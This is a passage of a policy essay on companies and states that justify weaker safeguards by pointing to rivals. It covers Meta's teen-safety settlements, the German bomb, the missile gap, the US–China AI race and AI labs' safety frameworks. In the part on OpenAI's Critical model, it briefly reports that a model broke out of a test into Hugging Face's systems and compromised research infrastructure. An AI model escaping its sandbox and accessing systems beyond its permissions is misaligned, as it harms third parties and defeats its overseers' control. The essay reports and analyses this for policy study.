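Meta does campaign for one common rule, which would require app stores, mainly Apple's and Google's, to verify users' ages and get a parent's approval before a teenager downloads an app. Utah passed the first such law in March 2025, and Texas and Louisiana followed. In July 2025, Bloomberg reported that Meta was helping to fund the Digital Childhood Alliance, a group that lobbies for these laws.

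A good argument for checking ages in the app store is that a parent could prove a child's age once instead of once per app, and dozens of small developers wouldn't have to collect identity documents. Apple objects that everyone would have to hand over sensitive information even to download a weather app, and Google has accused Meta of trying to offload its responsibilities. The check also wouldn't cover someone who uses Instagram through a web browser.

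The campaign would certainly shift costs to other companies. Google also owns YouTube, so this may be a case of raising a rival's costs, although the rule would help Meta even if the two companies didn't compete. The bigger weakness is that such a rule wouldn't have solved the problem in Meta's documents, because better information about age protects a child only if the app acts on it. In 2020 Instagram already had millions of users who had truthfully said they were teenagers, and it chose not to make their accounts private.

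Meta would seem more sincere if it backed laws requiring both age checks by app stores and safe default settings by platforms. But its settlement with the states requires it to improve its own methods of finding underage users, so it can't rely on the app stores for everything.

### The verdicts and settlements of 2026

Meta lost two prominent cases over harm to young users in the spring of 2026, according to OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026). One was a jury verdict in Los Angeles in March. The Next Web's *Snap, YouTube, and TikTok settle school addiction lawsuit* (2026) reports that the three companies settled the first school district case to approach trial in May, while about 1,200 other districts' cases were still pending. Meta later settled as well.

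A case that California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey brought against Meta went to trial in Oakland on August 18, according to the California Attorney General. Eight days later, Meta settled with nearly all the states. It admitted no wrongdoing, according to Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026). The judge signed the agreement the same day, and Meta has six months to change its products, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

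News reports give different totals for the settlement. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that the main agreement, with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, is worth up to $17.1 billion, and that Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion. Meta combines the two for a total of $18 billion. It has guaranteed about $12.7 billion of this over ten years, or roughly 0.6 percent of its 2025 revenue each year. Rob Lalka, a business professor at Tulane University, told Gioino that the national deal comes to $40 or $50 per resident, compared with about $445 in a separate case that New Mexico won.

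Teenagers will have a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, which only a parent can lift. The apps will also lock them out from midnight to 6 a.m., mute most notifications during school hours and hide like counts. Direct messages are exempt from the time limit and the night block. An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance for five years. The privacy group EPIC calls the terms an improvement but says that most of them closely match duties that a growing number of states already impose. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineer who has testified against the company, objects that the terms don't require Meta to show that harm has fallen.

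### Paying states to bind rivals

Meta will pay the remaining $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok each adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night block and age checks, and each pay a matching $5.3 billion. Half of Meta's money depends on each company, so if TikTok agreed, the states would collect $5.3 billion from TikTok and another $2.65 billion from Meta. According to some accounts of the deal, including The Star's *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026), Snap must also adopt similar protections.

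If its rivals join, Meta will also extend its night block to nine hours and change its limit to one hour per app. The new limit would halve the time allowed for a teenager who uses only Instagram, but one who spends an hour on each app could continue as before.

This conditional commitment is much more precise than most because it specifies which rivals count and what they have to do. Meta would also have to pay more if they did it. The requirement that rivals match the payment is harder to justify, because whether teenagers switch apps depends on what the apps allow, not on how much their owners have paid the states. The same sum would also be a far heavier burden for TikTok than for Google.

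Gioino contrasts the clause with the 1998 tobacco settlement. Under both, a company that signs pays less if competitors don't, but the cigarette makers' payments fell only if they lost market share to those competitors. Meta keeps its $5.3 billion even if no teenagers leave for TikTok.

Platformer, a technology newsletter, complains that Meta is presenting a "game of prisoner's dilemma" as moral leadership. But the clause doesn't show which game Meta is in, because in all five games described earlier, including deadlock, a company that has to keep a safeguard does better if its rival keeps it too. Once the states had bound Meta, it had good reason to want TikTok and YouTube bound as well, whatever it would have preferred beforehand. Swift and Dinzeo (2026) point out in *Meta's $17bn settlement with US states puts TikTok, Snap, YouTube on notice* that the deal could benefit Meta in this way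 while leaving its core recommendation business largely intact. Meta's actions in 2020, when it was free to choose, are better evidence of its preferences.

Two days after the settlement, TikTok, YouTube and Snap had still said nothing about joining, according to *TikTok, YouTube, Snap hold key to ultimate success of US states' deal* (Swift, 2026). About a month later, TikTok settled with Alabama on similar terms, partly in identical language. *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026) found no precedent for a company paying state officials to impose rules on its competitors. TikTok's agreement also includes a bonus, which gives Alabama $183.8 million on top of an initial $116.2 million if enough other states settle with TikTok.

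These deals may eventually produce something close to a common rule, but companies and state lawyers will have negotiated it in private. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) points out that neither side gets everything it wants in a settlement. A legislature could have set the same limits for every platform without asking any of them to pay for the others' participation.

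If the rivals stay out, Meta's commitment to the time limit and night block lasts five years instead of ten. Meta also has to share data, from users who consent, with a new research foundation. If the foundation can combine that data with data from other apps, it may be able to measure how many teenagers switch to TikTok when Instagram locks them out. That would be much better evidence for or against Meta's argument than anything the company has published.

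## Arms races: when the rival is a state

A legislature can hold Instagram and TikTok to the same rule, but no authority can hold two great powers to one. Governments also hide their weapons programs, so a government that builds a weapon because it believes its rival is building one may be guessing. In the cases of the German atomic bomb and the Soviet missile force, the facts about the rival's program later became known.

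### The German bomb

Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938. In August 1939, Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that the discovery could lead to extremely powerful bombs, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Germany also had first-rate physicists, so the fear of a German bomb was reasonable. The United States set up the Manhattan Project in 1942 and had spent about $2 billion on it by the end of 1945.

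But in 1942 German officials decided against a large effort to build an atomic bomb, because they didn't expect to finish one in time to affect the war. So for most of the Manhattan Project, the United States had no rival in the race. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, sent a mission called Alsos to Europe to learn what the Germans had. In November 1944, its chief scientist found papers in Strasbourg showing that the German work was still at an early stage.

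Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, left the project in December 1944 after learning that Germany had given up its own bomb project. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who quit for reasons of conscience. In a 1985 essay, Rotblat recalled asking colleagues why they stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. Because Rotblat was writing forty years later, his essay is weak evidence of how common each motive was. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

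### Does conduct change when the reason disappears?

If a claimant does something only because of a rival, it should stop when the rival drops out. This test needs some care, because abandoning a project late is different from never starting it.

Suppose a weapon costs $10 billion to build, and a government values it at $12 billion as protection against one rival and at $3 billion for everything else. If the rival drops out at the start, the government should cancel the weapon. If the rival drops out after the government has spent $8 billion, finishing the weapon costs only $2 billion, so its other uses justify finishing it. The government would then have good reason to continue even though it was sincere about the rival and would not have begun without it.

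Continuing after the rival is gone doesn't prove that the original reason was a pretext. It suggests that the claimant had other reasons strong enough on their own to justify continuing, or that nobody reconsidered. To tell these two explanations apart, one can check whether the claimant had mentioned the other reasons earlier, and whether it reviewed its decision when it learned that the rival was gone.

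The Manhattan Project passes the first check. In September 1944, two months before the discovery in Strasbourg, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan. The war in the Pacific was still killing many people, and an invasion of Japan would have killed many more. American leaders could also expect other countries to learn to build bombs eventually.

It does worse on the second. Historians have found little sign that anyone in charge reconsidered because of the news from Strasbourg. Some of the other reasons for building the bomb were also not why the scientists had joined. Rotblat remembered Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Groves confirmed the gist in 1954, testifying that he had regarded Russia as the enemy from about two weeks after he took charge.

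The Manhattan Project began as a race with Germany, but it gave a reason to race to the Soviet Union, which greatly expanded its own program after Hiroshima and tested a bomb in 1949.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957 on a rocket designed as an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). American intelligence agencies then had to guess how many such missiles it would deploy. The table gives their successive figures from National Intelligence Estimates that are now public.

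| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | Could reach 100 in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 by mid-1961 |
| August 1960 | By mid-1961, 150 (CIA), 200 (Air Force) or 50 (Army and Navy) |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers in place |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers in place |

Even the last figure was too high, since the Soviets seem to have had about four launchers at their main operational base. Their first ICBM was bulky and slow to fuel, so they built few and waited for a better one. The United States already had dozens of ICBMs.

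The early estimates relied heavily on what Soviet factories could produce. American spy planes had photographed only part of the country, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted of turning out missiles like sausages. The estimates fell sharply in 1961, when photographs from the new Corona satellites covered most of the places where missiles could have been.

Several groups gained from the error. The Air Force, which operated America's ICBMs, gave the highest forecast, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. Missile manufacturers stood to win orders. John F. Kennedy used the supposed gap against the Republicans in the 1960 election, and Khrushchev benefited for as long as Americans believed his boast. This doesn't prove that anyone lied. But when forecasts match the forecasters' financial interests, it makes sense to ask for one from someone who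 would gain if the threat were small. In 1960 the Army and Navy's forecast was the closest to the truth, though still far too high.

Once the gap disappeared, the United States kept building and eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. It had a decent reason to build some of them, because missiles in underground silos are much more likely than bombers on runways to survive a surprise attack. It also had to plan years ahead for whatever the Soviets built next. But Defense Secretary Robert McNamara conceded in 1967 that with more accurate information the country wouldn't have needed such a large arsenal. Khrushchev reacted by sending missiles to Cuba in 1962, partly to make up for having so few that could reach the United States from the Soviet Union.

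### Why the United States might be unable to slow down

American officials and AI companies now often argue that the United States can't slow AI development because China won't. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants AI companies to move more slowly but still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable." One reason he gives in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

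The best case for relaxing safety commitments to compete with a rival state starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as capable as people at nearly all mental work. A country that had AGI could automate research, including research on better AI, and might turn a lead of months into economic and then military dominance. If that country were a dictatorship, it could make its rule permanent and extend it abroad. Americans who held back would have given up the ability to prevent that, and no court could restore it.

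A leading country could also use some of its lead to work on safety, which a country that had fallen behind could not do. And a treaty would be hard to police. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's view that a meaningful pause would require well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped.

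This is an argument from public necessity. It is stronger than most of those that companies make, because a country's loss of independence may be permanent, while a bank can recover from losing business to a laxer rival.

### RAND's model of the race

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, turn the argument into a model for the research organization RAND. Each of two countries chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to build AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If only one accelerates, the careful country still wins with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both suffer an expected cost *c* from unsafe AGI. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

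(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is what a country gains in the race by accelerating alone. With *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.3, it equals 16. The table shows one country's payoffs when the cost is below 16 and when it is above 16.

| Outcome | *c* = 10 | *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 60 | 60 |
| Only this country accelerates | 66 | 46 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |
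| Only the rival accelerates | 34 | 14 |

The first column is a prisoner's dilemma, and the second is an assurance game. The race is a prisoner's dilemma only if both governments think the danger of unsafe AGI is fairly small compared with the prize. A claimant who says the danger is enormous is describing an assurance game, in which a way to verify restraint could be enough for both governments to hold back.

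In both columns, a country whose rival accelerates does better to accelerate too. This result depends on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger. If the added danger lowered each country's payoff by 20, both would get 30 instead of 50 in the first column when both accelerated. A country facing a racing rival would then do better to stay careful and get 34, which would make the game chicken. Any reduction greater than 16 would have the same effect. Abraham and colleagues list the assumption among those that future work could change.

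They also consider countries that choose a pace and keep to it over many rounds, with some chance that AGI arrives in each. In the first column, accelerating alone gains a country 6 if AGI arrives. If the chance of arrival is 10 percent per round, restraint is stable as long as careful development yields at least 0.67 more than accelerating alone in the rounds before AGI. If the chance is 50 percent, it must yield at least 6 more. A deal is therefore easier to sustain while AGI still seems far away.

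### Does racing make the rival race?

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma. A country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival does. They then make two changes:

- When both race, each gets 1 instead of 2, because haste increases several risks of catastrophe. Some of these would remain even if engineers could make AI obey its owners, such as a preventive war or a small group using AI to seize power.
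- Racing alone is worth 3 instead of 4, because a small technical lead may not bring military dominance. A rival could also steal the leading model or sabotage the data center.

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but on these payoffs alone, a country still never does worse by racing than by holding back. Racing now ties with restraint if the rival holds back, and scores 1 to restraint's 0 if the rival races.

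Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument therefore also depends on the claim that a country which races makes its rival more likely to race. Suppose China would hold back with a probability of 20 percent if the United States raced. Racing would then be worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 to the United States. Restraint would be worth more if it made China at least 47 percent likely to hold back. The payoff numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes, so the 47 percent is just an illustration. But whether the United States should race depends largely on how much its conduct affects China's, and neither Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum nor the advocates of racing have measured that.

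They give two reasons to expect an effect. First, racing may convince the other side that it has to race to protect itself, or that mutual restraint is hopeless. Second, a country that isn't racing can use cooperation or deterrence to stop its rival from racing. Deterrence would mean threatening to sabotage the rival's AI projects. They warn that this could lead to nuclear escalation and would at best delay the rival. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race whatever happens.

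Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that the United States could lose a race it helped to start. Even if it didn't lose, the race could lead to war, for instance if one side feared that the other was about to gain a decisive advantage, or if governments let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons. The third risk is that people lose control of AI, in which case it would hardly matter which country had built it.

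Rendall and colleagues also point out that AI capabilities are harder to count than planes or missiles. Belief in the missile gap ended when satellites could photograph launch sites. Satellites can see large data centers, but not how capable the models inside are, so a mistaken belief about China's progress could last much longer. Rendall and colleagues cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people associated with the United States had created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. Much of the lobbying came from technology companies, which would gain from lighter regulation. The story's origin is a reason to check the claim, but it isn't enough to reject it, because China has its own reasons to keep such a project secret.

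American conduct is also hard to reconcile with the argument. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate on Anthropic's behalf that access to advanced chips was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Yet the Trump administration has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. It may have hoped to earn revenue or keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware. But a government that drops safeguards to avoid losing any ground to China should be even more reluctant to sell China chips that could help it catch up.

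Anthropic's conduct fits its argument better, since it gives up revenue by turning away customers that are majority-owned by Chinese companies. Its support for export controls is weaker evidence, because it has a commercial interest in keeping chips from its Chinese competitors.

### How far behind China is

The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. We can't assess the claim "we can't slow down" without knowing how long the delay would be. A six-week delay for a safety test would use up about a fifth of a seven-month lead, while a three-year pause would be about five times as long as the lead.

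A delay may set the United States back less than it seems, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and would have less to copy if the United States slowed down. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's main advantage is its computing power, about nine times China's, rather than its few months' lead in research. As AI takes over more of the research, computing power should speed up progress more directly, and the United States could use it to catch up after a slowdown. The advantage would shrink if export controls failed, or if China pooled its computing power in one project and the United States did not.

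Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. Lifland proposes pausing AI research as soon as possible and negotiating with China. The United States would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and would then go as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland takes the Chinese threat seriously but would use the negotiations to test it. Lifland also specifies in advance what evidence would justify going faster, which most versions of the competitive necessity argument don't.

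### What China already requires

Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required companies to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer the public any AI service that could influence public opinion. Under the accompanying technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments that included testing their models for dangerous behavior.

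These safeguards address a different problem from the one that worries most people who want to slow AI down. The mandatory tests focus heavily on political and illegal content, and they don't limit how powerful a model a company may train or use internally. But they show that China is willing to delay a product until it passes a test, even though its companies are behind. Americans who oppose mandatory testing before release therefore can't assume that China would never accept it. Whether China would agree to a slowdown is much less certain.

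### The incident hotline

On September 20, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries warn each other about serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out chip export controls. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts saw room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite the mistrust between the two governments.

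Within a week, after a summit in Washington, both governments confirmed that they would set up a communication channel for AI incidents and hold talks in November, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports. They also planned to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises. President Xi Jinping said that AI must develop under human control, while President Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026).

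Bessent said on November 10 that the U.S.-China talks would cover how to assess advanced models before release and keep them under human oversight (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the planned AI incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

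The hotline doesn't require either country to slow down or allow either to inspect the other's laboratories, so it can't provide the assurance that RAND's second column calls for. But the talks give the United States an easy way to test its claim that China won't match American safeguards. It could offer to require one specific safeguard at home, such as a test for dangerous capabilities before release, if China did the same. A refusal would support the claim, while an acceptance would remove it as a reason for not having American safeguards.

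## AI safety frameworks that make commitments depend on rivals

Several AI companies have written into their own safety policies how they will respond to a careless rival. OpenAI reserves the right to lower its requirements if another developer produces a dangerous system without proper safeguards. Anthropic goes further, making its strongest promises only for situations where competitors are careful or far behind.

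### What a safety framework promises

In a frontier safety framework, a developer of the most capable AI models sets out which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if a model has them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea, and Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks.

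Most of the promises require safeguards if a model crosses a capability threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model has a "High" capability if it could help someone with basic training make a known biological weapon, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A "Critical" capability, such as planning and carrying out new kinds of cyberattack on well-defended targets, requires safeguards even during development. The company itself decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them.

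### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, and only part of the revision concerned rivals. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI also stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI said persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm, a reason that doesn't depend on what other companies do.

The new clause on rivals lets OpenAI lower its own requirements for a type of capability if another developer produces a High or Critical system of that type without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only systems that a rival has released, but the framework also covers unreleased ones. OpenAI must meet four conditions before lowering its requirements.

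OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done. If the rival's model is public, outsiders can repeat much of this work. A university or a government testing institute can ask the model for help with a cyberattack, try to get around its refusals and publish the results. Nobody outside the rival can do that with an unreleased model, so OpenAI would have to rely on leaks, government intelligence or the rival's own statements. Outsiders also can't see most of what a company does to protect its models from theft.

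OpenAI must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment. Anyone can check for an announcement, but only insiders would know if OpenAI lowered a requirement without making one. Employees can ask for a summary of a model's test results and report suspected violations, which makes a secret change riskier.

The third condition is the most important and the hardest to check. OpenAI has to assess that the change would not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm," but it doesn't define "meaningfully." It makes a general promise to explain its decisions to release models, but doesn't specifically promise to publish this assessment.

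Suppose 100 people want to use AI to make a biological weapon, and a rival's unguarded model could help 60 of them. The other 40 can't get access to it or can't make it work. OpenAI's safeguards are still useful because they stop those 40. Small increases in risk can also add up, like the beans in Glover's story of the bandits. If ten developers each raised the overall risk by 2 percent, and each judged that too little to matter, the total would rise by about 22 percent.

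Finally, OpenAI must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to prove it. Outsiders could check part of this by running the same attacks on both companies' models. OpenAI already publishes such figures for its own models. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model. But a company's models may refuse more of these requests than a rival's while its security against theft is weaker, and there is no agreed way to combine the two measures into an overall comparison.

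Being more careful than a reckless rival is also a low standard. If the rival blocked 10 percent of harmful requests, OpenAI could drop from blocking 90 percent to 11 percent and still satisfy the fourth condition. Only the third condition would prevent this drop. Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar point about Anthropic in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, arguing that a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough. Two companies with OpenAI's clause couldn't use it to make their safeguards weaker than each other's, because each would have to remain the more careful one. But a third company with no safeguards could give both a reason to relax theirs.

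Even OpenAI's normal requirement, that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, sets no fixed level, so outsiders can't easily tell when OpenAI has fallen short of it. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the new version clearly better than the old one, but says it "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI has to be that its safeguards work.

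OpenAI can take a careless rival into account without using the clause or meeting its four conditions. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the safeguards for an ordinary release are sufficient, it considers the risk from other companies' models and the safeguards on them.

### How OpenAI handled its first Critical model

OpenAI doesn't seem to have invoked the clause. The framework had its most serious test in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused any work with Astra that didn't meet new security requirements.

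Another OpenAI model had recently broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In response to both events, OpenAI, among other steps, paused one kind of training for two weeks for models it planned to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which now takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. On September 1, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical but judged the safeguards sufficient for release.

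OpenAI said the security work had caused great cost and delay, but it never cited a careless rival in these announcements as a reason to do less. This is fairly weak evidence that OpenAI will accept a competitive disadvantage for the sake of safety, because it was also protecting itself. The models that attacked Hugging Face had compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

The episode also showed how loosely the framework binds OpenAI. The company had promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Instead, it halted only part of the work on Astra and classified the model as Critical before publishing an update. OpenAI could reply that it had specified the necessary controls by then, but outsiders had no published standard to compare them with.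 Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way, but in early December the April 2025 version still appeared to be the latest.

### What Anthropic gave up in version 3.0

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy contained a stronger promise, which the company described in 2024 as a "commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund likewise read the policy's first version as a promise to pause if the company couldn't protect a model properly before it reached the next level of danger.

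Anthropic called these sets of protections AI Safety Levels. It defined in detail the third level, ASL-3, which was mainly meant to prevent people with modest resources from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect in May 2025 and later reported that it had been able to do so alone at a reasonable cost. It left the higher levels mostly undefined.

Version 3.0 replaced the promise to pause with three things:

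- plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its rivals do
- recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic won't commit to following alone
- commitments that depend on competitors, set out in Appendix A

Anthropic's plans for itself and its recommendations for all developers differ most for the most powerful models. For AI that could automate AI research, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that not even a team backed by a leading state could use or steal the model to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Its own plans at that level include ambitious security research, records of all critical development work and published reports on risk, but not a guarantee that the model will be safe enough.

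Anthropic's main justification was public necessity, the claim described earlier that pausing alone could make the world less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that this was still a forecast. The only evidence so far about how hard the promise was to keep came from ASL-3, which had been manageable.

The new policy makes the argument harder to use casually. Suppose Anthropic believes the industry's models are very risky but wants to go ahead, partly because rivals will do so anyway. Its Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months, must then compare its models and safeguards with its rivals' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. The report must also describe the benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and seek regulation.

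If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors.

These requirements cover much of what the second, third and fourth premises call for. But Anthropic defines the comparison in terms of risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems," which treats rivals' behavior as fixed. If rivals respond to what Anthropic does, part of that risk is avoidable, and the risk inequality discussed earlier can give a different answer from Anthropic's comparison.

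### The three scenarios in Appendix A

| Scenario | Evidence that triggers it | Anthropic's commitment | Would it delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | "Clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | "Strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument for its safety | Match or exceed their overall protection | Yes, until it does |
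| A competitor has a better safeguard | "Strong evidence" that the safeguard is a significant improvement and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor, or about the same | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Anthropic judges the evidence in all three scenarios, though it admits that it will often lack enough information and have to use its best judgment. Outside reviewers may criticize its Risk Reports, and about once a year a third party will check whether it followed its main procedures, but the policy doesn't let any outsider decide that a scenario applies.

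Anthropic justified the change by citing a situation in which rivals are close and at least one is careless. In that situation, it says it would strongly consider a pause, but it does not promise any delay.

One competitor can also cancel the second commitment for everyone. Suppose four competitors are close to a highly capable model, and Anthropic has a 70 percent chance of getting strong evidence that each one is careful, independently of the others. The chance of getting that evidence about all four is only 24 percent.

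The first commitment weakens as Anthropic delays, because delaying shrinks its lead. If Anthropic starts eight months ahead and considers a two-month lead insignificant, it has promised at most six months of delay, however dangerous the model still is. This limit makes sense if a careless rival is about to catch up, but much less sense if the rival is careful, so it matters a great deal whether the second commitment applies in that case.

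### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, and not all of the revisions weakened it. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that Anthropic could pause even when Appendix A didn't require it. The company used that freedom in November, pausing the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). According to Anthropic, Version 3.2 let the Trust order an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers.

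Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8 and seems to be the latest, reduced the number of employees entitled to see a complete Risk Report. Before, all staff with regular security clearance could see one. Now Anthropic has to show it to at least 200 people, and the rest get a copy with minimal redactions. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of some of the information and its own growth as reasons for the change. Version 3.4 also requires Anthropic to disclose when it has redacted something from the public report.

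The change with the most effect on rivals is to the definition of a "highly capable" model, the only kind to which the first two scenarios in Appendix A apply. A model is highly capable if it has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. That happens when models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or when AI dramatically speeds up progress. Anthropic originally defined a dramatic speedup as fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Version 3.1 clarified that the rate of progress itself has to double, and version 3.4 excluded the case in which AI only keeps the rate from falling.

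If progress would have fallen to half its usual rate without AI, and AI made up the difference, then AI would have doubled the rate from what it would have been. Anthropic wouldn't count this as a dramatic acceleration, because it wants to detect runaway self-improvement, and a steady rate of progress isn't a sign of that. But a narrower definition of dramatic acceleration also means that Anthropic's commitments about rivals take effect later.

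Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported in November that Anthropic had activated part of its safety framework. If that was the part about automated research, the first two scenarios are no longer hypothetical.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind made a broader reservation in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It described its protections as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It didn't specify how many developers would have to do so, or promise to announce a change. An outsider would therefore find it harder to hold Google DeepMind to its commitments than to hold OpenAI to its own.

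Meta built the comparison with rivals into its thresholds. Its 2025 Frontier AI Framework reserved the strictest measures for a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack. If a rival's public model already made the same attack possible, Meta's model would no longer uniquely enable it, and Meta could relax its measures without invoking an exception. OpenAI avoids this problem in its High threshold for biological weapons by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's reckless release today doesn't change the baseline.

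### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Anthropic changed its policy through a procedure it had published, so the change didn't violate the policy's terms. Karnofsky (2026), who works at Anthropic, personally defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones.

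But Karnofsky concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast," as Odysseus did to resist the Sirens. Employees had contributed to that impression, including Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic who defended such policies in a 2023 post called *RSPs are pauses done right*. But unlike Odysseus, who told his crew to ignore him if he asked to be untied, Anthropic could release itself, because its board could approve a new policy at any time.

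The old warning doesn't fit the events very well either. It concerned developers that failed to keep similar commitments, but Anthropic dropped its promise in preparation for a situation that it said hadn't happened yet. It could have kept the promise until it could point to a particular rival.

Critics argue that a promise is worth little if a company revises it when it becomes hard to keep, and the timing of some changes supports them. Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect in May 2025 and, that same month, removed sophisticated insiders from the list of people ASL-3 security had to stop. On February 10, 2026, it wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for AI research, and two weeks later it replaced the policy. Anthropic gave reasons for both changes. For the first, it argued that the dangers ASL-3 was meant to address came mainly from large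 numbers of users, not from a few employees who might steal a model. That may be right, but the argument would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it a year earlier.

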